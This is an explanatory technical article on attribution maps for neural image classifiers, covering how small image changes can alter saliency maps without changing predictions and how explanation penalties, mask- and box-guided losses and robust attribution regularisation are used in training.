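# Training image classifiers with explanation penalties for interpretable and attack-resistant attributions

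## What is an attribution map, and how can it be changed without changing the prediction?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns a label such as "sunflower" or "malignant". An attribution map, or saliency map, is an array the size of the image that gives each pixel a score for its contribution to that label. Drawn as a heat map, it should show which parts of the image the classifier relied on. Developers use these maps to debug networks, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

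The maps often look like scattered noise. They are also unstable. Someone can alter an image too slightly for a viewer to notice and get an entirely different map, even though the classifier's label stays the same. One remedy is to smooth the map after training. Another is to train the classifier with an explanation penalty, a term in the training objective that depends on the map, so that its maps come out sparser, smoother or harder to disturb.

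### Scores, losses and penalties

The classifier is a function $f$ with adjustable weights $\theta$. For an image $x$, it computes a score, or logit, for each of the $K$ classes, $f(x)_1, \dots, f(x)_K$, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

Training needs a measure of error. The loss $\ell(x, y; \theta)$ is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Natural training adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss over the training images is small, and does nothing else. A regularisation term is a second quantity that the training has to keep small at the same time:

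$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\, \ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda\, R(x,y;\theta) \,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. A common choice of $R$ is the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights and does not involve explanations. With an explanation penalty, $R$ is a function of the attribution map, so two networks with equally good predictions can have different values of the training objective if their maps differ.

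### The input gradient and Integrated Gradients

For a linear classifier, attribution is easy. If the score of a class is $w^\top x + b$, then the size of the weight $w_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the weights of that local approximation as the map:

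$$g(x) = \nabla_x f(x)_c$$

The input gradient is the derivative of the score of class $c$ with respect to each pixel. Computing it takes a single backward pass. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the attribution map keeps whichever of the three derivatives has the largest absolute value. The score is the logit rather than the softmax probability, which can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

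Such maps do carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their network was trained only on image labels, and the method had an error of 46.4%. The winning entry, which was not restricted to image labels, had an error of 29.9%.

The input gradient measures sensitivity at one point, though, so it can be zero even for an input that contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$ is the standard building block of image networks. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the map assigns $x$ zero attribution, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1.

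Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects the gradient along the whole way from a baseline image $x^0$, usually a black one, to the image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x^0, x) = (x_i - x^0_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x^0 + t\,(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

In the one-variable example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is one half, the distance travelled is 2, and the attribution is therefore 1, exactly the change in the output. This holds in general, and the property has the name completeness:

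$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x^0, x) = f(x) - f(x^0)$$

The proof is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum, which takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per image.

The starting image in the formula doesn't have to be black. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) apply the formula between a photograph $x$ and a slightly altered copy $x'$, using the loss instead of the class score. The scores $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')$ then divide the change in the loss among the pixels that changed. Several explanation penalties use the scores in this form.

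### Two pixels

A classifier with two input pixels shows how a map can change while the prediction stays the same. Each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, the score of class A is $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and the score of class B is always 0.3. This is a very small ReLU network, because $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Suppose we darken the first pixel by 0.01 and brighten the second by the same amount.

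| | Original image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) |
| Score of class A | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| IG from the black image | (0.51, 0) | (0, 0.51) |

The label is A both times, with the same score, but the map has completely reversed. A change of 0.01 is about two and a half steps on the usual 255-level grey scale, which nobody would see.

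IG does no better than the plain gradient here, because the first pixel is always brighter than the second on the straight line from black to the original image. IG taken between the two images gives −0.005 to the first pixel and +0.005 to the second. Neither score is zero, but they add up to zero, as completeness requires when the output has not changed.

Both maps in the table are correct, because at each image the score depends only on the brighter pixel. They differ because the function has a kink where the two pixels are equal. Large ReLU networks have very many such kinks. The taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear and its gradient is piecewise constant, so a short step across the border between two pieces hardly changes the output but makes the gradient jump. Curvature is the general term for how fast the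 gradient changes from place to place.

### From attacks on predictions to attacks on maps

Researchers already knew that tiny alterations can make a network misclassify an image. The standard defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta) \Big]$$

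The pixel budget, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The inner maximisation searches for the alteration $\delta$ that most increases the classifier's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that alteration. A training program approximates the maximisation with a few gradient steps on the image, then updates the weights on the altered image as it would on an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way still classified 46% of the test images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

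Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the budget and changed the target. Let $A(x)$ be the attribution map at image $x$ and let $D$ be some measure of how different two maps are. An attribution attack is then a search for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(A(x),\, A(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i f(x+\delta)_i = \arg\max_i f(x)_i$$

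An attribution attack tries to change the map as much as possible within the budget while keeping the predicted class the same. An attack on the prediction instead succeeds when the label changes. Robust accuracy, which is accuracy on images altered to cause mistakes, therefore doesn't directly measure how well a classifier's maps resist attack. For example, the two-pixel classifier would label every image within 0.01 of the original correctly, but a change of that size could still alter its map substantially.

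How much a map has changed depends on the choice of $D$, and two measures are common in this literature. Top-k intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scored pixels that are still among the top $k$ after the attack. Kendall's tau compares the full ordering of the pixels. It is the number of pixel pairs that both maps rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. Tau is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. In the two-pixel example, the top-1 intersection is 0 and tau is −1, the lowest possible value of each.

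Ghorbani and colleagues measured rank correlation with Spearman's coefficient. Chen and colleagues replaced it with Kendall's tau because, on photographs of traffic signs and flowers, Spearman's coefficient often stayed high even when the maps looked clearly different. The two remaining measures also have problems, and they can disagree.

### What the attacks achieved

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact network, classified correctly. They attacked three kinds of map: the input gradient, IG, and DeepLIFT, which passes relevance scores back through the layers of the network. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the highest-ranked pixels. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible across the image, and a third raised the scores inside a region chosen beforehand. They used the third to move the bright part of the map for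 a correctly recognised trailer truck to a cloud above the truck.

The predicted label stayed the same in every case, and the network's confidence did not change significantly. Even when the experimenters only moved each pixel up or down by 8 grey levels at random, the original and altered maps shared on average fewer than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels, for all three kinds of map. An ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 by 224 has about 50,000 pixels, so these are the top 2%, and two unrelated maps would share about 2% of them. Deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. IG was the hardest of the three to disturb, which is one reason later work on training concentrated on it.

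However, the figure for random noise overstates how much the maps visibly changed. Random noise reshuffled pixels locally but left the overall shape of the maps mostly unchanged, while the centre-of-mass attack made changes a person would notice.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, a naturally trained network correctly classified an image of a windflower both before and after an attribution attack. Only one of the 1,000 top pixels in the original IG map (0.1%) was still in the top 1,000 after the attack. Kendall's tau between the two maps was 0.26, a weak positive correlation, because tau also counts the many low-scored pixels that people ignore.

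An attack of this sort scrambles a map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also dictate what the new map will look like. They chose a target $A^t$, any picture at all, and searched for the altered image $x+\delta$ that minimises

$$\|A(x+\delta) - A^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second keeps the network's entire output, not only the winning class, close to its original value, and $\gamma$ balances the two. In one demonstration, the map of a dog photograph became the map of a cat photograph. In another, the heat map became a line of text stating that it had been manipulated.

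The experiments tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network, with 100 images for each method and a few thousand search steps per image. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results, and the attack also worked on CIFAR-10. For anyone who relies on the maps, this finding is more serious than the untargeted one, because an experienced reader may notice that a scrambled map looks wrong but won't notice a copy of a believable map.

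The gradient is constant inside each linear piece of a ReLU network, so its own derivative is zero and gives a gradient-based search no direction to follow. Both groups therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, during the search, then confirmed that the finished images also worked against the original ReLU network's maps. Training with an explanation penalty has the same problem, because it also has to differentiate a gradient.

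Newer papers show that the problem persists. *eXIAA* (2025) used a black-box attack to disrupt input gradients, IG and a DeepLIFT variant in two network architectures on ImageNet. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extended targeted manipulation to CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, again without changing the predictions.

Ghorbani and colleagues said that their attacks do not show attribution methods to be broken. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. The fault lies in the network, whose sensitivity differs so much between two images that look the same. A linear classifier is immune because its map is its weight vector $w$ for every image, so Ghorbani and colleagues suggested training networks in ways that limit their non-linearity. Chen and colleagues began from the same attacks when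 they designed a penalty on changes in IG. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists regularising the model as a separate class of defence.

### What users need from a map

People want attribution maps to be sparse as well as stable, meaning that the attribution is concentrated on few pixels. Researchers often measure sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same score and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all the attribution. A sparse map is easier to read, but it may highlight the wrong pixels.

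*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the model's output, and no others. The usual test, deletion, masks the image from the highest-scored parts downwards and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the parts back, measuring how quickly confidence rises. Neither test measures whether the map looks sensible to a doctor. In the paper's study of breast MRI scans, most of the maps made for a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but the methods that produced them performed very differently on deletion.

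An attribution map can also be faithful but unstable, as the two-pixel maps were. A program that returned the same picture for every image would be perfectly stable, but its user would learn nothing about the classifier.

Researchers most often locate the harm in medicine. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a case in which a classifier calls a pathology image malignant and the map highlights one section of the tissue, so the clinician examines or biopsies that section. The classifier also calls a second, indistinguishable image malignant, but the map for that image highlights a different section. The diagnosis is the same, but the biopsy goes to the wrong place, or at least to one chosen for no good reason.

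Ghorbani and colleagues had measurement error in mind as well as malice. Measurement error is common in pathology, though tampering with a slide to change its heat map may be rare. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 studies of explanations for tissue images. Gradient-based heat maps, including IG, are familiar in that field, and their known weaknesses include sensitivity to the scanner, the stain and the hospital. The review therefore lists stability across scanners and stains as something to check in an explanation, along with faithfulness and clinical plausibility.

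How much damage an unstable map does depends on whether doctors act on it, and they appear to. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which retina specialists who saw a model's predictions together with attribution maps were more accurate than both unassisted readers and the model alone. Still, regulators have already approved AI tools that detect cancer in pathology images, such as Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen, and an expert panel cited by Innani and colleagues rated explainability as recommended, not essential, for AI-based biomarkers. On that view, a tool that has proved itself in clinical trials can be used without an explanation of each prediction.

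## How does constraining explanations differ from training on target saliency maps?

Suppose a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water behind them, so its attribution map highlights the lake. The map may be stable, because it still highlights the lake after an attack, and sparse, because only a narrow strip of water has high scores. In that case, a penalty on unstable or scattered maps would not correct the classifier. Someone would have to supply the bird's location.

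### Three kinds of loss

Each of the following can serve as the term $R$ in the training objective. A stability penalty measures the distance between the model's map at an image $x$ and the same model's map at a nearby image $x'$:

$$R_{\text{stab}} = \|A(x') - A(x)\|_1, \qquad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The 1-norm adds up the absolute changes over all pixels. The model produces both maps, so nobody has to annotate anything. The term penalizes large changes between the maps, but its value doesn't depend on which pixels score highest.

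A shape penalty depends on a single map:

$$R_{\text{shape}} = s\big(A(x)\big)$$

Here $s$ measures an undesirable property of the map. The simplest choice for sparsity is $\|A(x)\|_1$, and a smoothness penalty sums the differences between neighbouring pixels. Shape penalties need no annotations either. They can remove scattered noise, but they don't constrain where the attribution falls or directly compare the maps of similar images.

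A target loss brings in a map $T(x)$ from outside:

$$R_{\text{target}} = d\big(A(x),\, T(x)\big)$$

The target may be a mask that a person drew, a bounding box, a record of where people looked, or the map of another network (the teacher). The measure $d$ may be a distance or a cross-entropy. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) gives this general form for what it calls explanation-guided learning. A target loss can discourage the use of the background, but it needs targets for at least some training images. It constrains the map only at those images and doesn't limit how fast the map changes around them.

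Researchers use the term "attribution priors" inconsistently. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) reserves it for penalties without human annotation and calls training on masks or boxes "model guidance". Other researchers call the masks themselves attribution priors.

### The two-pixel classifier again

The classifier $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and its two images, $x = (0.51, 0.50)$ and $x' = (0.50, 0.51)$, illustrate the differences. Suppose pixel 1 shows background and pixel 2 shows the object, so the target map is $(0, 1)$ and a mask of forbidden pixels contains pixel 1. The table compares this classifier with two linear ones, using the input gradient as the saliency map.

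| | $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at $x$ | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient at $x'$ | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Stability penalty (1-norm of the change) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape penalty (1-norm of the gradient at $x$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared gradient at $x$ on forbidden pixel 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Squared distance at $x$ to the target (0, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

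The stability penalty is zero for both linear classifiers, even though the last one relies only on the background. The two losses that use outside information do distinguish them. The 1-norm is the same for all three functions, so a constraint on total size cannot separate them.

If the training image is $x'$ instead of $x$, the gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is $(0, 1)$. The mask penalty and the distance to the target are then both zero, but the stability penalty is still 2. A network can therefore match the target exactly on a training image and still have a saliency map that reverses when each pixel changes by 0.01.

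### Masks of where not to look

Much later work starts from the loss that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed in *Right for the Right Reasons*. An annotator marks the pixels that should not matter. With $B_d = 1$ for a marked pixel, $B_d = 0$ for any other, and $p_k$ the probability of class $k$, the loss for one image is

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \sum_d \Big( B_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log p_k(x) \Big)^2$$

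plus the usual penalty on large weights. The second term shrinks the gradient at the marked pixels and leaves the rest of the map free. Ross and colleagues considered the opposite approach, which is to make gradients large at relevant pixels. They decided against it because a confident classifier should often have small gradients even there, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients ought to be.

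Ross and colleagues' main image test was Decoy MNIST, handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test images, against 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as areas the network should not rely on, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

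The experiment also showed that $\lambda$ can be hard to choose. Developers normally pick the value with the best accuracy on held-out validation images, but if those images contain the same misleading squares, that value may leave the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two terms of the loss are about equally large. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger $\lambda$ the network did no better than guessing.

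The masks need not cover the whole training set. Two different rules could classify a set of tiny colour images equally well, but the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Ross and colleagues had to mark the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the set, to make it switch to the other rule. Fifty images were enough if every training batch included annotated examples.

### Bounding boxes

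Pixel-accurate masks are expensive, so Rao and colleagues tested bounding boxes on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two collections of everyday photographs that often show several kinds of object. They compared four losses. In the table, $M$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, $A^+$ is the positive part of the map, and a hat marks a map scaled to a maximum of 1.

| Loss | Formula, summed over pixels | Effect inside the box | Effect outside |
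|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | $\frac{1}{HW}\sum \lvert M - \hat{A}^+ \rvert$ | Pushes every score to the maximum | Pushes scores to zero |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | $-\sum M \log \hat{A}^+ \,/\, \sum M$ | Pushes every score to the maximum | None |
| RRR*, adapted from Ross and colleagues | $\sum (1-M)\,\hat{A}^2$ | None | Pushes scores to zero |
| Energy | $-\sum M A^+ \,/\, \sum A^+$ | Raises the total, in any arrangement | Lowers the total |

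A box around a bicycle also contains the road visible through its frame. The $L_1$ loss pushes attribution onto that road too, whereas the Energy loss depends only on the share of positive attribution inside the box. In the experiments, the Energy loss gave the best trade-off between that share and classification performance. It was also less sensitive to careless annotation. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% barely changed its results but made those of the $L_1$ loss much worse. With boxes on only 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs), the share of attribution inside the box rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of the predicted labels, fell by 0.3 points.

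Rao and colleagues found that improving the placement of the maps generally reduced accuracy somewhat, although classification sometimes improved slightly. Accuracy fell because context helps with classification. If bicycles appear with riders in both the training and the test photographs, a network that ignores riders loses useful information.

The benefit is clearer when the background stops predicting the class at test time. In the Waterbirds-100 training set, waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds always on land, but the test set mixes them. The Energy loss, using boxes for 1% of the training images, raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%. Rao and colleagues then reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the permitted region was everything outside the box. Accuracy on the same group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%.

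The starting figures of 43.4% and 56.6% add up to 100% because an unguided classifier can't distinguish the two tasks. The two tasks' labels agree on every training image, so only the box indicates which rule to learn. A stability penalty couldn't do this because it would be the same for both tasks.

### Human attention and teacher networks

A box shows where an object is, but people don't use every part of an object to recognise it. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used maps from ClickMe, a game in which a player reveals parts of a photograph until a partner, in this case a neural network, can name the object. The game produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet images. With $\phi$ as the human map and $g(x)$ as the input gradient, the target loss is

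$$\sum_i \big\| \big(z(P_i(g(x)))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+ \big\|_2$$

The function $P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to the $i$-th of several scales, $z$ rescales it to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average parts. The loss therefore compares the locations of important regions and ignores the absolute size of the gradient. This removes the difficulty that led Ross and colleagues to penalise only irrelevant pixels. Images without a human map contribute only their classification loss.

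For a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, alignment with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. Alignment is the rank correlation with the human maps, divided by the agreement among people. Raw alignment figures should be treated with some caution because people tend to click near the centre of an image. A single average ClickMe map, used for every photograph, matched the human maps better than about half of the 84 ordinary networks in the study did.

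A behavioral experiment gives better evidence that the ViT itself changed. Fel and colleagues gave people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal, and varied how much of the important region was visible. After alignment, the ViT's accuracy followed the human pattern more closely, although the loss does not involve partly hidden pictures.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) adjusted only the attention weights of a ViT to match maps of where people look in photographs. A control model trained on the same human maps, paired with the wrong photographs, gained less alignment on all five measures. Accuracy did not suffer, and the ImageNet results were 222 times more probable if accuracy was unchanged than if it had changed. This is useful for anyone who wants more human-like maps, but it is not evidence that the model now classifies for better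 reasons. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the equivalent procedure reduced the correlation with human maps from 0.39 to 0.11 and ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

Target maps can also come from a teacher network instead of human annotators. *Learning to Look* (2025) takes target maps from a vision-language model and trains a convolutional network's class activation map, a coarse map computed from its last layers, to match them. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, so both maps are first scaled to sum to 1. This removes the need for human annotation, but the student may learn the teacher's mistakes. In a preliminary experiment, *From Attribution to Action* found that masks from ready-made segmentation models can be imprecise and can make the classifier worse. It therefore trains the mask-producing network together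 with the classifier.

### Does a better match make a better classifier?

Ross and colleagues reasoned that if an explanation faithfully describes a model's behaviour, constraining the explanation should change the behaviour. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* by building two chest X-ray tasks, each with a misleading clue. In one, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one image collection, while most of those in the test set came from another. In the other, the clue to pneumonia was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back, and the test set again reversed the relationship.

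The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. Overlap is the area shared by the expert mask and the highest-scored pixels of the input gradient, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
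| Classification loss only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Loss of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

GradMask, like the loss proposed by Ross and colleagues, penalises gradients outside the mask. ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's internal activations for the full image and for a copy with the area outside the mask shuffled, so it uses the mask without computing a saliency map. On pneumonia, ActDiff had by far the best AUC but slightly lower overlap than ordinary training. GradMask had the best overlap but classified no better than chance. The gains on the heart task are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they are weaker evidence.

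On a synthetic task, where the shortcut was a small box in a corner, models with better saliency maps did also classify better. Viviano and colleagues suggest that in real images the misleading feature may not occupy a separate region. A convolutional network also applies the same filters across the whole image, so filters it has learned inside the mask can still respond to similar patterns outside. They acknowledge that their data sets were small and the shifts were extreme.

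Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a larger comparison, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch, a background that matched the label, or a tint over the whole image. They tested two target losses. One penalises the share of attribution outside the object, which is nearly the same as Rao's Energy loss, and the other rewards similarity between the map and the object mask. A third method, called Sufficiency, uses the mask to remove the background from a copy of the image and trains the network to classify that copy too.

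The target losses raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and improved the maps less. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the weight of each loss for its accuracy without the shortcut, so a poor choice of weight is unlikely to explain the small gains from the target losses. The improvement in the maps carried over to other gradient methods, including IG, much better than to methods that cover parts of the image and observe the output. If the network had stopped using the shortcut, the change should have appeared under all of these methods. The results fit Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise it directly. None of the training methods worked well against the tint, which covers the object as well as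 the background.

Other results from 2026 are more favourable to target losses, at least on ordinary test images. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a target loss with two ways of altering the background, using the same masks for all three. Across six combinations of model and data set, the loss averaged 68.6% accuracy, against 67.6% and 67.4% for the altered backgrounds. To make its map, the loss divides the image into 50 regions and searches for the few that best support the prediction, rather than using gradients. If the top region lies off the object, the loss penalises the model's confidence when it sees only that region, along with any drop in confidence when the region is missing. This resembles training on masked images, which may explain why the method affects behaviour more than a gradient penalty does.

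The same comparison found that training with older target losses can lower accuracy. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object masks, an ordinary fine-tuned ViT had an accuracy of 79.1%, and its most important region fell on the object in 87% of cases. Training with XIL, which suppresses attribution outside the mask, raised that share to 91% but lowered accuracy to 70.1%. The loss of Ross and colleagues raised the share to 90% without reducing accuracy. Chen, Sun and colleagues warn that overlap with a mask doesn't prove that the model relies on the masked object.

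### Borderline cases

Some methods don't clearly belong to one group. If the mask of Ross and colleagues marks every pixel as forbidden, their loss becomes a penalty on the size of the gradient and needs no annotator. They also trained a classifier, marked the pixels with the largest gradients, and used those pixels as the mask for a second classifier, which had to avoid them. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition recovered the ordinary test accuracy, although no annotator had marked the grey squares. A person still has to judge which of the resulting classifiers bases its predictions on the best reasons.

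*Divisive Decisions* (2025) combines human and model-generated targets for two-class problems. One version trains the map for the correct class to match human annotations or eye-tracking data, and the map for the wrong class to match the inverse of the model's own map for the correct class. Singh and colleagues use the image itself as the reference, so they don't need to collect targets.

Teacher maps can also limit instability. Li, Feng and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness via Attention Transfer*, took the map $T(x)$ of a naturally trained network on the unaltered image and trained a student's map $A$ to match it twice, once on the same image and once on an attacked copy $x'$. By the triangle inequality,

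$$\|A(x') - A(x)\| \;\le\; \|A(x') - T(x)\| + \|A(x) - T(x)\|$$

If both terms on the right are small, the student's map can't have changed much between the two images. This guarantee covers only the attacked copies generated during training, which are made to change the label rather than the map. Li and colleagues were aiming for robust accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 they report 63.8% under a 20-step attack, against 51.6% for the best earlier method.

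Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, in *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, a workshop paper from 2022, pursued attribution robustness with a teacher. They observed that networks trained with the IG penalty of Chen, Wu and colleagues have stable maps that often miss the object, while adversarially trained networks have maps that follow the object but change under attack. Their objective therefore contains both kinds of loss:

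$$\min_\theta \; \ell(x', y; \theta) + \|\Delta \mathrm{IG}\|_1 + \lambda\, \|J_S(x) - J_T(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $x'$ is an attacked image, $\Delta \mathrm{IG}$ is the change in the IG scores, and $J_S$ and $J_T$ are the input gradients of the student and of an adversarially trained teacher. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the network trained with only the IG penalty had a top-k intersection of 72.1%. Further training with the combined objective raised it to 73.5% and slightly improved ordinary and robust accuracy. The two kinds of loss are therefore compatible, though the network already had most of its stability without the teacher.

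To measure the quality of the maps as well as their stability, Gali and colleagues multiplied the stability score by the map's agreement with a reference map. This combined score rose from 51.5% to 55.4%. But the reference came from an adversarially trained network, like the teacher, so the score partly measured how closely the student resembled what it was trained to copy. The data sets had no human masks to use as a reference instead, though ten people agreed that the maps from the IG penalty alone were poorly aligned with the objects.

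## How does training against the worst-case change in attributions work?

The IG penalty in Gali and colleagues' combined objective comes from Robust Attribution Regularization, a method Chen and colleagues published in 2019. The method needs no target map. For each training image, it searches for the slightly altered copy that changes the attributions most, then adjusts the network's weights to make that change smaller. Adversarial training has the same structure but searches for the copy with the highest loss. Later penalties have scored better than Robust Attribution Regularization, though most keep its two-part design.

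### The objective

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, \ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x, x')\big) \Big]$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the loss with the correct label $y$ held fixed, so it depends only on the image. $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')$ is the list of IG scores for the change in loss from $x$ to $x'$, and the size function $s$ turns this list into a single number. If $x'$ equals $x$, every score is zero, and so is the penalty.

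The obvious size function is the 1-norm. It gives the version that Chen and colleagues call IG-NORM:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, \ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{x'} \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\big\|_1 \Big]$$

IG-SUM-NORM sets $\lambda = 1$ and adds the plain sum of the scores to $\beta$ times their 1-norm. By completeness, the plain sum is $\ell(x',y;\theta) - \ell(x,y;\theta)$. The loss on the original image cancels, which leaves

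$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ \max_{x'} \big\{\, \ell(x',y;\theta) + \beta\, \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\big\|_1 \big\} \Big]$$

IG-NORM trains on the original image and penalises attribution changes around it. IG-SUM-NORM trains on the altered image, as adversarial training does, and adds an attribution penalty.

Chen and colleagues also wrote a version that limits the average alteration over the whole data set, so some images may change a lot if others change little. Its inner problem is to maximise $s(\mathrm{IG}) - \gamma\, c(x,x')$, where $c$ measures the size of an alteration and $\gamma$ sets how heavily it is penalised. Because this is so close to the original formula, they ran their experiments with the fixed budget per image.

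### The two training steps

The attack step keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. It starts from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly moves $x'$ a short way in the direction that increases the inner term, trimming the total change if it exceeds the budget. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it takes 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. The resulting image $x^*$ produces a large attribution change, though not necessarily the largest possible.

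In the gradient step, $x^*$ stays fixed and the weights change. For IG-NORM, the program lowers

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda\, \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x^*)\big\|_1$$

by ordinary gradient descent, and then moves on to the next batch of images.

Both steps differentiate IG, which requires second derivatives. For a ReLU network's class scores, these are zero inside each linear piece. The search for $x^*$ still has a nonzero gradient to follow because each IG score contains the distance $x'_i - x_i$ and because the cross-entropy loss is curved. However, the derivative omits the jumps at the boundaries between linear pieces, where the network's gradient changes most.

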